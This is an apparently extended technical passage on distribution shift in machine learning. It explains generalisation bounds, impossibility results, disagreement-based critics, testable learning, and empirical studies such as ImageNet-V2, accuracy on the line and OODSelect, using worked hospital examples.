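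Sometimes this bound is exact. In the example of the shortcut that agreed with the label in 95% of source cases and 5% of target cases, the distance is 0.9. For the model that follows the shortcut, the bound is 5% + 90% = 95%, which is its actual error after the reversal. But the distance depends only on the two distributions, so the model that follows the stable feature gets the same 90 points added to its 15%. Its bound is a useless 105%, even though its error stays at 15%. For the hospital with older patients, the bound is 43.8% and the true error is 11%.

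The densities have to cover inputs and answers together. After a pure concept shift, the distance between the input densities is 0, even if every label has reversed. Under covariate shift, the distance between the input densities equals the distance between the joint densities, so comparing the inputs is enough, but only if we already know that the shift is a covariate shift.

Before an unknown shift, nobody has $q$ or any sample from it, so nobody can compute the distance. The 0.3 in the example would have to be an assumption that at least 70% of the target distribution overlaps with the source. Even with target data, finite samples are not enough to estimate this distance for arbitrary distributions, as Redko and colleagues point out. If records include precise measurements, two samples from the same hospital will have no record in common. The event "this record is one of our 10,000 source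 records" then covers all of one sample and none of the other, so a naive estimate of the distance is 1.

### Differences that matter to the model

Two distributions can also differ in ways that no model under consideration would notice. If the new hospital gives its patients serial numbers that the old one never used, the total variation distance is 1, although the models may ignore serial numbers completely. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, replaced it with a distance that counts only the differences a given class of models $\mathcal{F}$ can pick up. Take any two models in the class, measure how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs, and find the pair for which these two rates differ most:

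$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal F}\Big|\Pr_{P}\big[g(x)\ne g'(x)\big]-\Pr_{Q}\big[g(x)\ne g'(x)\big]\Big|$$

For example, if every model in the class classifies patients by an age cut-off, two models with cut-offs at 50 and 65 disagree about the patients between those ages. Half of $d_{\mathcal F}$ is then the largest difference between the hospitals in the share of patients in any one age band.

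Under the 0–1 loss, the bound for every model $f$ in the class is

$$R_Q(f)\;\le\; R_P(f)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)+\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\big[R_P(g)+R_Q(g)\big]$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best joint model, the single model in the class whose source error and target error have the smallest sum. Call that model $g^*$. The proof takes three steps:

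1. When $f$ is wrong about a target case, either $g^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the target error of $f$ is at most the target error of $g^*$ plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
2. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most their rate in the source plus $\frac12 d_{\mathcal F}$, by the definition of the distance.
3. When they disagree on a source case, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

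The bound is the sum of these terms. The source error $R_P(f)$ can be estimated from labelled source data, and $d_{\mathcal F}$ from unlabelled source and target inputs. In practice, the developer trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it succeeds, the larger the distance. The result depends on how flexible the classifier may be. Redko and colleagues show two mixed clouds of points that a straight line cannot separate but a curved boundary separates fairly well, so the distance is much larger for the more flexible class.

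A flexible class also needs far more data for a reliable estimate. The version of the bound for finite samples adds a margin of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled cases from each place, $1-\delta$ is the confidence and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the flexibility of the class. A linear classifier with nine features has a VC dimension of 10. At 95% confidence, 10,000 cases from each hospital then give a margin of 57 percentage points, and a million give about 7. Large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee is usually empty in practice.

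The hospital cannot estimate $\lambda$ from unlabelled target data, however much it has, because $\lambda$ includes an error rate in the target. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some model does well in both places. If the hospital had enough target labels to check this assumption, it could use them to measure its own model's error directly and would not need the bound. Even when every term is known, the bound may be far too high. Suppose that, in the example of the two hospitals, two models in the class disagree about all the older patients and no others, and no model beats the existing one in either hospital. The bound is then 3.8% + 40% + 14.8% = 58.6%, while the true error is 11%.

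Before an unknown shift, the hospital can estimate only the source error. For the other two terms, it must assume that models in this class could barely distinguish the future inputs from the current ones, and that one model in the class would predict well in both places.

### Assumptions that are not enough

A better algorithm might seem able to do without one of these assumptions, especially if the shift is a pure covariate shift. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined every algorithm that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions in pairs:

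| What holds | Is it enough for low target error? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift, and one model has low error in both places | No |
| Covariate shift, and the inputs look similar to the model class | No |
| The inputs look similar, and one model has low error in both places | Yes, by the bound above |

For any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a task that meets both assumptions but on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of returning a model with a target error of at least 50%. But when the inputs look similar in both places and one model suits both, the bound does not need the covariate shift assumption.

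The example with the children gives the idea behind the first row. Suppose all the target patients are children, and the class contains, for each world, a model that is right about everyone in it. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, but no algorithm can distinguish the two, so any algorithm is wrong about at least half the patients in one of them.

For the second row, the theorem uses source and target inputs that are similar but never identical. Suppose each patient has a single measurement between 0 and 1, and every model in the class predicts "ill" below some cut-off and "healthy" above it. The source patients have measurements of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, up to 0.99, and all are healthy. The target patients have measurements of 0, 0.02, 0.04, up to 0.98, and all are ill. No measurement occurs in both groups, so a single rule can assign the correct label to every measurement, and covariate shift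 holds. The two sets of inputs are also almost indistinguishable using models from this class, because the shares of source and target patients between any two cut-offs differ by at most 2 percentage points.

A cut-off at 0 classifies every source patient correctly but every target patient incorrectly. The best joint model is barely better, with a combined error of 98%. If the target patients had all been healthy instead, the cut-off at 0 would have classified both groups perfectly, and the algorithm would have received the same data.

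A developer could reasonably assume that similar patients tend to have the same diagnosis, since an illness is unlikely to come and go with every hundredth of a unit in a measurement. Such assumptions help, but learning may still require a great deal of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) assumed covariate shift, a very strong relationship between the two distributions, and a small class of models containing one that is perfect for the target. The number of cases required still grew without limit as the number of possible inputs grew. The developer still needs source data to learn which diagnosis goes with each kind of record, and thirty yes-or-no entries already allow more than a billion different records. Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which most of the necessary cases can be unlabelled target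 cases, which are usually cheaper to collect.

### When every label is known but the target is not

An unknown shift is harder than the problem these theorems address, because the developer doesn't even have unlabelled target data. Another result in the survey by Redko and colleagues shows that lacking such data can matter even when the source data determine the correct label of every possible input.

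Suppose patients with low or high blood sugar are ill and those with normal blood sugar are healthy, and a third of the source patients are in each group. The hospital has to use a model that flags everyone on one side of a single cut-off. The model can flag either the low group or the high group, but not both without also flagging the normal group. If the target patients are half low and half normal, the rule that flags low values is perfect, while the rule that flags high values misses every sick patient and has an error of 50%. If the target patients are half high and half normal, the two rules' errors are reversed.

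Every rule with a single cut-off is wrong about at least half the patients in one of these two futures. More labelled source data cannot help, because the developer already knows all the labels. A few unlabelled target records would be enough to choose the cut-off. A model with two cut-offs would remove the need to choose, since it could be right about all three groups. The failure occurs because a simple model has to favour some cases over others before anyone knows which will matter. A more flexible model avoids this failure, but it does not solve the problem of the children, whose labels are missing from the source.

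### Reweighting can help or harm

Reweighting the source cases to match the target inputs gave the correct error rate for the hospital with older patients. Reweighting can also be used in training, to give more weight to the kind of patients the model will be used on. But Ben David and colleagues showed in the same paper on impossibility theorems that reweighting can greatly improve the result in one task and ruin it in another, even though the algorithm receives the same data in both.

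In this example, patients again have one measurement between 0 and 1, and each model predicts "ill" below a cut-off. The source patients are spread evenly over that range, and all are ill except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The target patients all fall between 0.9 and 1. Without weights, the best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only about the 10% of source patients above 0.9. With weights, only those patients count, and they are all ill, so the best cut-off is 1.

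| Target patients between 0.9 and 1 | Target error without weights | Target error with weights |
|---|---|---|
| All ill, as in the source | 100% | 0% |
| All healthy | 0% | 100% |

(Redko and colleagues, who retell this example, print the label of the second target as if those patients were ill too, but the error rates they list are possible only if they are healthy.)

When the target patients are all healthy, covariate shift does not hold, because a patient with a measurement of 0.95 is ill in the source data but healthy in the target data. The example therefore does not count against reweighting when $P(y|x)$ stays the same, though only target labels could show that it does.

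The bound shows what went wrong. Reweighting removes the difference between the two sets of inputs, which the developer can measure. When the target patients are healthy, it also raises the combined error of the best joint model from 10% to 100%, which the developer can't see. Stavropoulos (2026) warns in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that methods that choose weights to make the measurable part of the bound small can increase the unmeasurable part by any amount.

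### A bound from the worst critic

In 2023 Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed a bound without the unmeasurable term. Unlike practical methods that predict accuracy on new data from past regularities, it comes with a proof, and it needs only unlabelled data from the target. The developer keeps the model $f$ fixed and trains a second model, the critic $g$, to agree with $f$ on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs as much as possible. The difference between the two rates of disagreement is called the disagreement discrepancy:

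$$\Delta(f,g)=\Pr_Q\big[f(x)\ne g(x)\big]-\Pr_P\big[f(x)\ne g(x)\big]$$

Suppose each input has one true label, $y^*(x)$, in both the source and the target. The error of $f$ is then simply its rate of disagreement with $y^*$, so its target error is exactly $R_P(f)+\Delta(f,y^*)$. Nobody can compute $\Delta(f,y^*)$ without target labels. But if the true labelling is no worse for $f$ than the worst critic in some class $\mathcal G$, then

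$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\Delta(f,g)$$

plus a correction for the size of the samples. This assumption takes the place of a small $\lambda$, and unlabelled data cannot confirm it either.

For the hospital where 30% of the target patients are children, suppose the model has 5% error on adults. If some critic can agree with the model about all the adults and disagree about all the children, the discrepancy is 0.3 and the bound is 35%, which is valid in both worlds. If the critics are less flexible and can disagree about only a third of the children, the bound drops to 15%, but the true error could still be 33.5% if the model is wrong about every child. Using a weaker class of critics thus lowers the bound but requires a stronger assumption about the truth.

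In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests of the method with critics made by retraining only a linear layer on top of the outputs of the model's own network. Such a critic can't learn new image features. If the model's network ignores the feature that distinguishes two kinds of tumour, for example, the critic may be unable to produce the labelling that would expose the mistake.

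Marchant and colleagues found another weakness, this one in how developers train the critic. The critic either disagrees with the model on an input or doesn't, so a count of disagreements provides no useful gradient for training. Developers instead use smooth substitutes called surrogate losses. One loss trains the critic to agree with the model on source inputs, and another trains it to disagree on target inputs. Marchant and colleagues proved that with more than two classes, the pair of losses Rosenfeld and Garg used can produce the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and no limit on the critic's flexibility.

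The reason is an imbalance between the two losses. A critic should disagree with the model wherever an input is more common in the target than in the source. But when the critic gives all $K$ classes equal probability, the loss for agreement pulls with strength $(K-1)/K$, while the loss for disagreement pushes with strength only $1/2$. The critic therefore agrees whenever the input is more than $K/(2K-2)$ times as common in the source as in the target. With ten classes this threshold is about 0.56, so the critic agrees on an input that is 1.5 times as common in the target, even though it should disagree. With two classes the threshold is 1 and the problem disappears.

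A critic that disagrees too little makes the bound too low, so the developer may trust a bound that the model's error exceeds. Marchant and colleagues designed another loss for disagreement and compared it with the original on 130 combinations of a shift and a model from 11 image datasets. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Its bounds failed less often at most confidence levels, but at very high confidence levels, bounds from both losses failed more often than they should have. When the researchers altered half the target images to make the bound fail, the new loss found the largest discrepancy in every case. It is therefore the better of the available losses, but a larger discrepancy doesn't prove that the bound holds, and the researchers warn that the method's assumptions may not always hold in practice.

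### Bounds that cover inputs and labels together

The disagreement bound does not apply if the meaning of an input changes. Several earlier bounds add a term for how much the labels change, measured as the average difference between the source labelling and the target labelling over all inputs. But Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this average has no definite value when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. If the source data include no children, for example, a child's target diagnosis has no source diagnosis to be compared with.

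Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing each target case with source cases that are similar to it. They use optimal transport, a method that matches up two distributions so that the total distance between matched inputs is as small as possible. (They add a small penalty that makes the matching unique.) A child would be matched with the adults whose records are closest. The bound has a term for each kind of change:

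$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+L_f\,L'\,S_X+L\,S_{Y|X}$$

Here $S_X$ is the average distance between matched inputs, plus the small penalty, and $S_{Y|X}$ is the average difference between the label distributions of matched inputs. The constant $L_f$ is the most the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the label, and $L'$ is the most it can change per unit of change in the output. Because of these limits, two matched cases with similar inputs and labels cannot have very different losses.

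Suppose a model predicts temperatures with an average error of 2 degrees in the source. Matched inputs are 3 units apart, the model's output changes by at most half a degree per unit, and matched labels differ by 1.5 degrees. With absolute error as the loss, $L$ and $L'$ are both 1, and the target error is at most 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 = 5 degrees.

Chen and Xia tested their method on data from a competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. They trained a small neural network on the largest family of enzymes and applied it to 179 other families. The estimated bound followed the actual errors closely and was mostly a little above them. The method also separated the increase in error due to new inputs from that due to changed labels, which could help a developer decide what to fix.

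However, they estimate the change in labels by comparing source labels with target labels, so the method needs labelled data from each new family. They describe it as a way to predict errors before deployment, but a developer with those labels could calculate the test error directly, as they did. The developer also needs a value for $L_f$, which may be very large for a neural network. The usual estimate of the distance between inputs is biased, and with $d$ features and $N$ cases the bias shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving it with 20 features would take about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia's estimator corrects for most of this bias.

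*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) develops the same framework further and adds experiments on two image datasets. The bound still depends on both measures of change, so before an unknown shift, a developer could use it only by assuming limits on how far the inputs will move and how much the labels of similar cases will change. These limits are more informative than a limit on total variation distance, because a small change to every patient's record counts as a small change under these measures.

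### Learners that may decline

A developer who can't promise a low error on every possible target could at least promise to check the target inputs when they arrive, and to refuse to use the model if they differ too much from the source. The critic can serve as this check. If it can disagree with the model far more on a batch of new patients than on source patients, the shift may be harmful. Marchant and colleagues tried this on records of heart patients with five levels of severity. The test separated shifted from unshifted batches with an AUC of 0.91 using only 10 unlabelled target patients, and 0.98 using 20. With the older loss, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.91.

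Testable learning with distribution shift turns this idea into a guarantee. A learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either accepts and returns a model, or rejects. Stavropoulos gives the standard definition, which has two requirements that must hold with high probability:

- If the learner accepts, the model's target error is at most $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\varepsilon$, where opt is the lowest source error in the class and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.
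- If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

The second requirement prevents a learner from meeting the first by always rejecting. But the definition still allows the learner to reject if the inputs differ at all, even when the model would have worked well.

With this option, the learner no longer fails in the example of the two worlds. Suppose again that the class contains a perfect model for each world, so opt and $\lambda$ are both 0. An accepted model must then have an error of at most $\varepsilon$, say 5%, in each world. Any model has an error of at least 15% in one of them, so the learner has to reject when it sees the children.

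The learner has no such protection against a pure concept shift. If a new treatment reverses which patients recover but their records look the same as before, the learner must accept. The guarantee still holds formally, because $\lambda$ is then 100%, but the hospital sees only the acceptance. As Stavropoulos notes, $\lambda$ generally can't be estimated without target labels. Anyone who relies on an acceptance therefore needs other grounds for believing that one model in the class suits both the source and the target.

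The standard guarantee is loose even without any shift. If the best model in the class has 5% error, its source and target errors add up to $\lambda = 10\%$, and the learner may return a model with an error of 15% plus the tolerance. Stavropoulos proposes a stricter requirement. For every other model $g$ in the class, the returned model's rate of disagreement with $g$ on target inputs may exceed $g$'s source error by no more than $\varepsilon$. The developer can check this without target labels. If $g$ is the best joint model, the returned model's target error is at most $g$'s target error plus their rate of disagreement, and therefore at most $\lambda+\varepsilon$. In the example, the limit falls from 15% to 10%, plus the tolerance.

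These guarantees also require knowledge of how the source inputs are distributed, and a lot of computing. One known algorithm learns linear classifiers when the source inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with no restriction on the target inputs. Its running time grows roughly like the number of features raised to the power $1/\varepsilon^2$. A tolerance of 10 percentage points therefore means an exponent of around 100, which is far too slow for a hospital to run on ordinary patient records with dozens of features. Stavropoulos shows that, under the stricter requirement, a broad family of algorithms must have an exponent of at least the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

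Other researchers let the learner abstain on individual cases instead of rejecting the whole target, which would allow a hospital to keep using the model for adults. Whether a model can reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs is a separate question. Either check can begin only once target inputs exist. A hospital that buys its model before the epidemic cannot know whether the learner will accept the new cases, so it needs doctors who can make the diagnoses if the learner doesn't.

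## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

The theorems show that a model with a good source score can fail after a shift, but not how often this happens. Researchers have therefore tested thousands of models on data that differ from the training data. In many of these tests, source accuracy closely predicted target accuracy, which is the strongest empirical argument for trusting a held-out score. More recent work has found large groups of cases on which models with better source scores do worse.

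### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019, developers had been comparing image models on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the same photo website, Flickr, for images uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images in ten classes.

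Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy on the original test set had a 95% confidence interval of 82.5% to 83.2%, but its accuracy on the new images was 72.2%.

The order of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet, a much older network, ranked 64th on both sets. A straight line described the relationship well:

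$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2 \text{ points}$$

The slope counts against one obvious explanation, that developers had gradually fitted their models to the old test images. In that case, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. (Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount.)

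The researchers think the new images were slightly harder, and they tested this by varying how they chose them. On average, 71% of workers had picked each original test image as an example of its class, compared with 73% for the main new set. Average accuracy on that new set was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When the researchers kept only images that at least 70% of workers had picked, the average share of workers who picked each image rose to 85% and the drop in accuracy shrank to 3.2 points. With the most frequently picked images, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. All three new sets came from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the researchers had removed wrong labels by hand. The selection method, a detail few people would think to report, therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

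### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules and random forests to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on source test data against its accuracy on target test data.

The points formed straighter lines after a probit transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so differences near 100% count for more. The $R^2$ values below give the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line accounts for:

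| Source | Target | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, from another image collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
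| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training it longer or giving it more source data usually moved it along the line but not off it. On this evidence, a developer who improves the source score can expect the target score to improve too.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one dataset, models detect tumours in tissue samples, and the target samples come from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added to every pixel, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

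### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, then pushes the two centres a distance $\beta$ in opposite directions along a random line $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the accuracies in the source and the target are related by

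$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term gives a straight line that is the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the direction of the weights. A random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this term is only about $\beta/(\gamma\sigma\sqrt{d})$ in size.

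With $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, a classifier with 95% source accuracy has a target accuracy of about 87.5%. In 10,000 dimensions, the random push typically changes this by about 0.1 points. If the push goes directly against the classifier's weights, accuracy falls to 74%. The tight line between source and target accuracy therefore depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models have learned. Shortcuts violate this condition because the models rely on the feature that changes.

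### The ranking and the level

These results are good evidence that models often keep their ranking when the data change, but much weaker evidence that they keep their level of accuracy. The best model on ImageNet lost more than 10 percentage points on new images chosen to resemble the old ones. Even when accuracy on new data is linearly related to accuracy on familiar data, predicting one from the other requires the line's slope and height, and Miller and colleagues needed labelled target data to fit each line.

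Even the ranking of models is less reliable than the $R^2$ values suggest. The ImageNet models tested by Recht and colleagues had accuracies from 21% to 83% on the original images, and over such a wide range a line can fit well even if models with similar accuracies change order. The model that ranked first on the original images ranked third on the new ones, and the one that had ranked fourth came first. These changes matter because developers usually have to choose among models whose accuracies are this close.

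*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both the ordinary and the rank correlation between source and target accuracy for larger collections of models. For tissue samples from one new hospital, the ordinary correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was 0.48. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.48 means that the model with higher source accuracy was also more accurate at the new hospital in about two out of three pairs.

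### When better models do worse

The earlier example with two features shows how the relationship between source and target accuracy can reverse. The stable feature is right 85% of the time everywhere, while the shortcut is right in 95% of source cases. Suppose each model follows the shortcut in a share $m$ of cases, chosen at random, and the stable feature in the rest. Its source accuracy is $85 + 10m$ percent. If the shortcut is right in 90% of target cases, target accuracy is $85 + 5m$ percent, so models that are more accurate in the source are also more accurate in the target. If the shortcut is right in only 5% of target cases, the same models have a target accuracy of $85 - 80m$ percent, which falls 8 points for every point gained in the source.

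A target dataset can contain some images on which the model with the better source score is more accurate and others on which it is less accurate. Suppose this model gets 70% right on three quarters of the target images, where a weaker model gets 72%, and 80% right on the remaining quarter, where the weaker model gets 50%. Its overall accuracy is 72.5%, against 66.5% for the weaker model, even though it is less accurate on the larger group of images.

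Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such hidden groups with a method called OODSelect (OOD stands for out-of-distribution). It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data and measure each one's source accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each target example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and give every target example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
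4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent so that the models' weighted target accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with their source accuracy.

In symbols, step 4 minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P,\ \mathrm{acc}_Q^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to the chosen size, and in practice most weights end up near 0 or 1.

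The table gives the largest subset for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Because they looked for the largest subset, many of these correlations are close to the cut-off. Smaller subsets often gave much stronger negative correlations.

| Target data | Examples | Correlation on all | Subset size | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
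| Chest X-rays, new institution | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, other groups discussed | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue samples, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue samples, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife, new camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects, another photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
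| Objects, sketches instead of photos | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking case is the X-rays, where models with better source accuracy tended to do worse on 77% of the images, even though the correlation over all the images was strongly positive. With 50,000 images, the negative correlation was −0.83. For the sketches and hospital 5, however, the rank correlation was positive, so the evidence for a reversal there is weak.

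A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the best models lose on the subset. It would be just as negative if they lost half a point as if they lost twenty.

### Could the selection create the effect?

OODSelect searches for negative correlations, and a search through thousands of examples can find them by chance. Suppose 1,000 models answer 20,000 questions by tossing coins, so their answers are unrelated to source accuracy. On about half the questions, the models with higher source accuracy will happen to do slightly worse. Each of these correlations is tiny, about −0.025 on average. But they are all negative, so they add up when we average each model's score over those 10,000 questions, and the correlation between source accuracy and average score is about −0.93.

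A new set of coin-tossing models would show no such correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked their results on models they had not used in the selection. They used 60% of their models to choose the subset, another 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. In a further test on the X-rays, they kept whole families of network designs apart, so the final models were of a different type from those used in the selection. The strength of the correlation changed, but they report the same conclusion. This is good evidence that the reversal is not a chance pattern among the models.

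They also compared the OODSelect subsets with others of the same size. Random subsets nearly always kept the positive correlation. The examples that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, as we would expect if all the models fail on them for much the same reason. For the X-rays, however, the 5,000 most frequently misclassified images had a correlation of −0.40, though the 5,000 that OODSelect chose reached −0.98.

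Wrong labels could produce a real reversal unrelated to shortcuts. If an X-ray of a sick patient is labelled "healthy," a better model is more likely to recognise the illness and be marked wrong. In a task with two classes, wrong labels alone would reverse the trend only if they made up more than half the labels in a subset, assuming the models find all the images about equally hard. That would mean more than 27,500 wrong labels in the large X-ray subset, which seems unlikely, but it is more plausible that most labels in a small subset are wrong.

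Another result counts against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description without training on the source data. Wrong labels should have penalised the better models here too, but across these models, accuracy on the source X-rays and accuracy on the selected ones had a correlation of 0.94. The comparison is not decisive, because the models may have seen the public datasets during their training.

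It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, and conditions affecting the lining of the lungs made up 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of all the X-rays. The researchers used language models to describe the subsets, but the results were unreliable. The reversal also did not appear in the images that a separate image model rated least similar to the source images. OODSelect needs target labels, and Salaudeen and colleagues held out models rather than patients, so a hospital still has no rule for identifying which new patients belong to the affected group.

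### Mislabelled training data

Wrong labels in the training data, like a shortcut that reverses, can break the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which have no real relationship to the answer.

Large neural networks can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The features that predict the correct answer can't explain a wrong label, so the model has to memorise it by giving weight to nuisance features, which are unrelated to the answer. On new cases from the same source as the training data, the effects of these many small weights mostly cancel out. They can stop cancelling if the data change so that the nuisance features shift together.

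Suppose a model adds up a score and predicts "sick" when it is positive. The useful features contribute +2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones. The model also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 independent nuisance features, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the source data. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the model's error there is 2.3%. If a shift lowers every nuisance feature by half a standard deviation, every score falls by 5. The model now classifies almost every sick patient as healthy, and its error rises to about 50% if half the patients are sick.

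In the 2024 preprint, Sanyal and colleagues prove a theorem that assumes the same conditions: the model gives noticeable weight to many nuisance features, the shift pushes against those weights, and most scores are not far from the boundary between the two answers. Under these conditions, the probability of an error approaches 1 as the model gives weight to more nuisance features.

More training data can lower target accuracy when some labels are wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong, a training set of 300 cases has about 60 wrong labels to memorise, and one of 3,000 has about 600. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, larger training sets raised source accuracy with or without wrong labels. Target accuracy also rose when all the labels were correct, but fell when some were wrong.

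The researchers found the same effect in more than 400 networks that classified satellite images. They had made the region of the world a shortcut for the label and corrupted labels with a probability of 50%. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, but weaker, when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

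A corruption rate of 50% is extreme, and the researchers built the shortcut into the data themselves. They argue that even a slight shift against the model's weights is enough to cause the reversal, but in their simulations it appeared only when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction most harmful to the model. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is usually within 7 degrees of a right angle to any given one, so a random shift is unlikely to cause the reversal. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' theory that a shift unrelated to the model leaves the line intact. Developers can remove one cause of the reversal by correcting wrong labels or by stopping training before the model memorises them.

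### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once target inputs exist, a developer can try to estimate the model's accuracy on them before any labels arrive. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. Most classifiers give a probability to each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The method has three steps:

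1. Run the model on held-out source cases and record its confidence and its error rate.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of source cases with lower confidence equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled target cases. The share with confidence below the threshold is the estimated target error.

For example, suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 source patients, and its confidence is below 0.71 for 50 of the 1,000. If its confidence is below 0.71 for 180 of 1,000 new patients, the estimated error is 18%. This estimate is correct if the model is wrong about 180 of the new patients, even if they are not the same 180.

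Garg and colleagues report that the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on shifts that included damaged images, rebuilt test sets and new subpopulations. Unlike the bound from the worst critic, this method offers no guarantee. Garg and colleagues also prove that, without restrictions on the model, target accuracy can be determined only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine $P(y|x)$ in the target.

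The same change in a model's predictions can accompany either a rise or a fall in its error. Suppose half the patients in the source data are ill, and a model that relies on a single test flags 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so its error is 20%. At a new hospital, it flags 36% of patients, down from 60%. If this is a label shift, the model still flags the same shares of ill and healthy patients, so 10% of the new patients are ill and the error rises to 28%. If it is a covariate shift, flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be ill as before, and the error falls to 17%. No method can tell from the flags alone which shift occurred.

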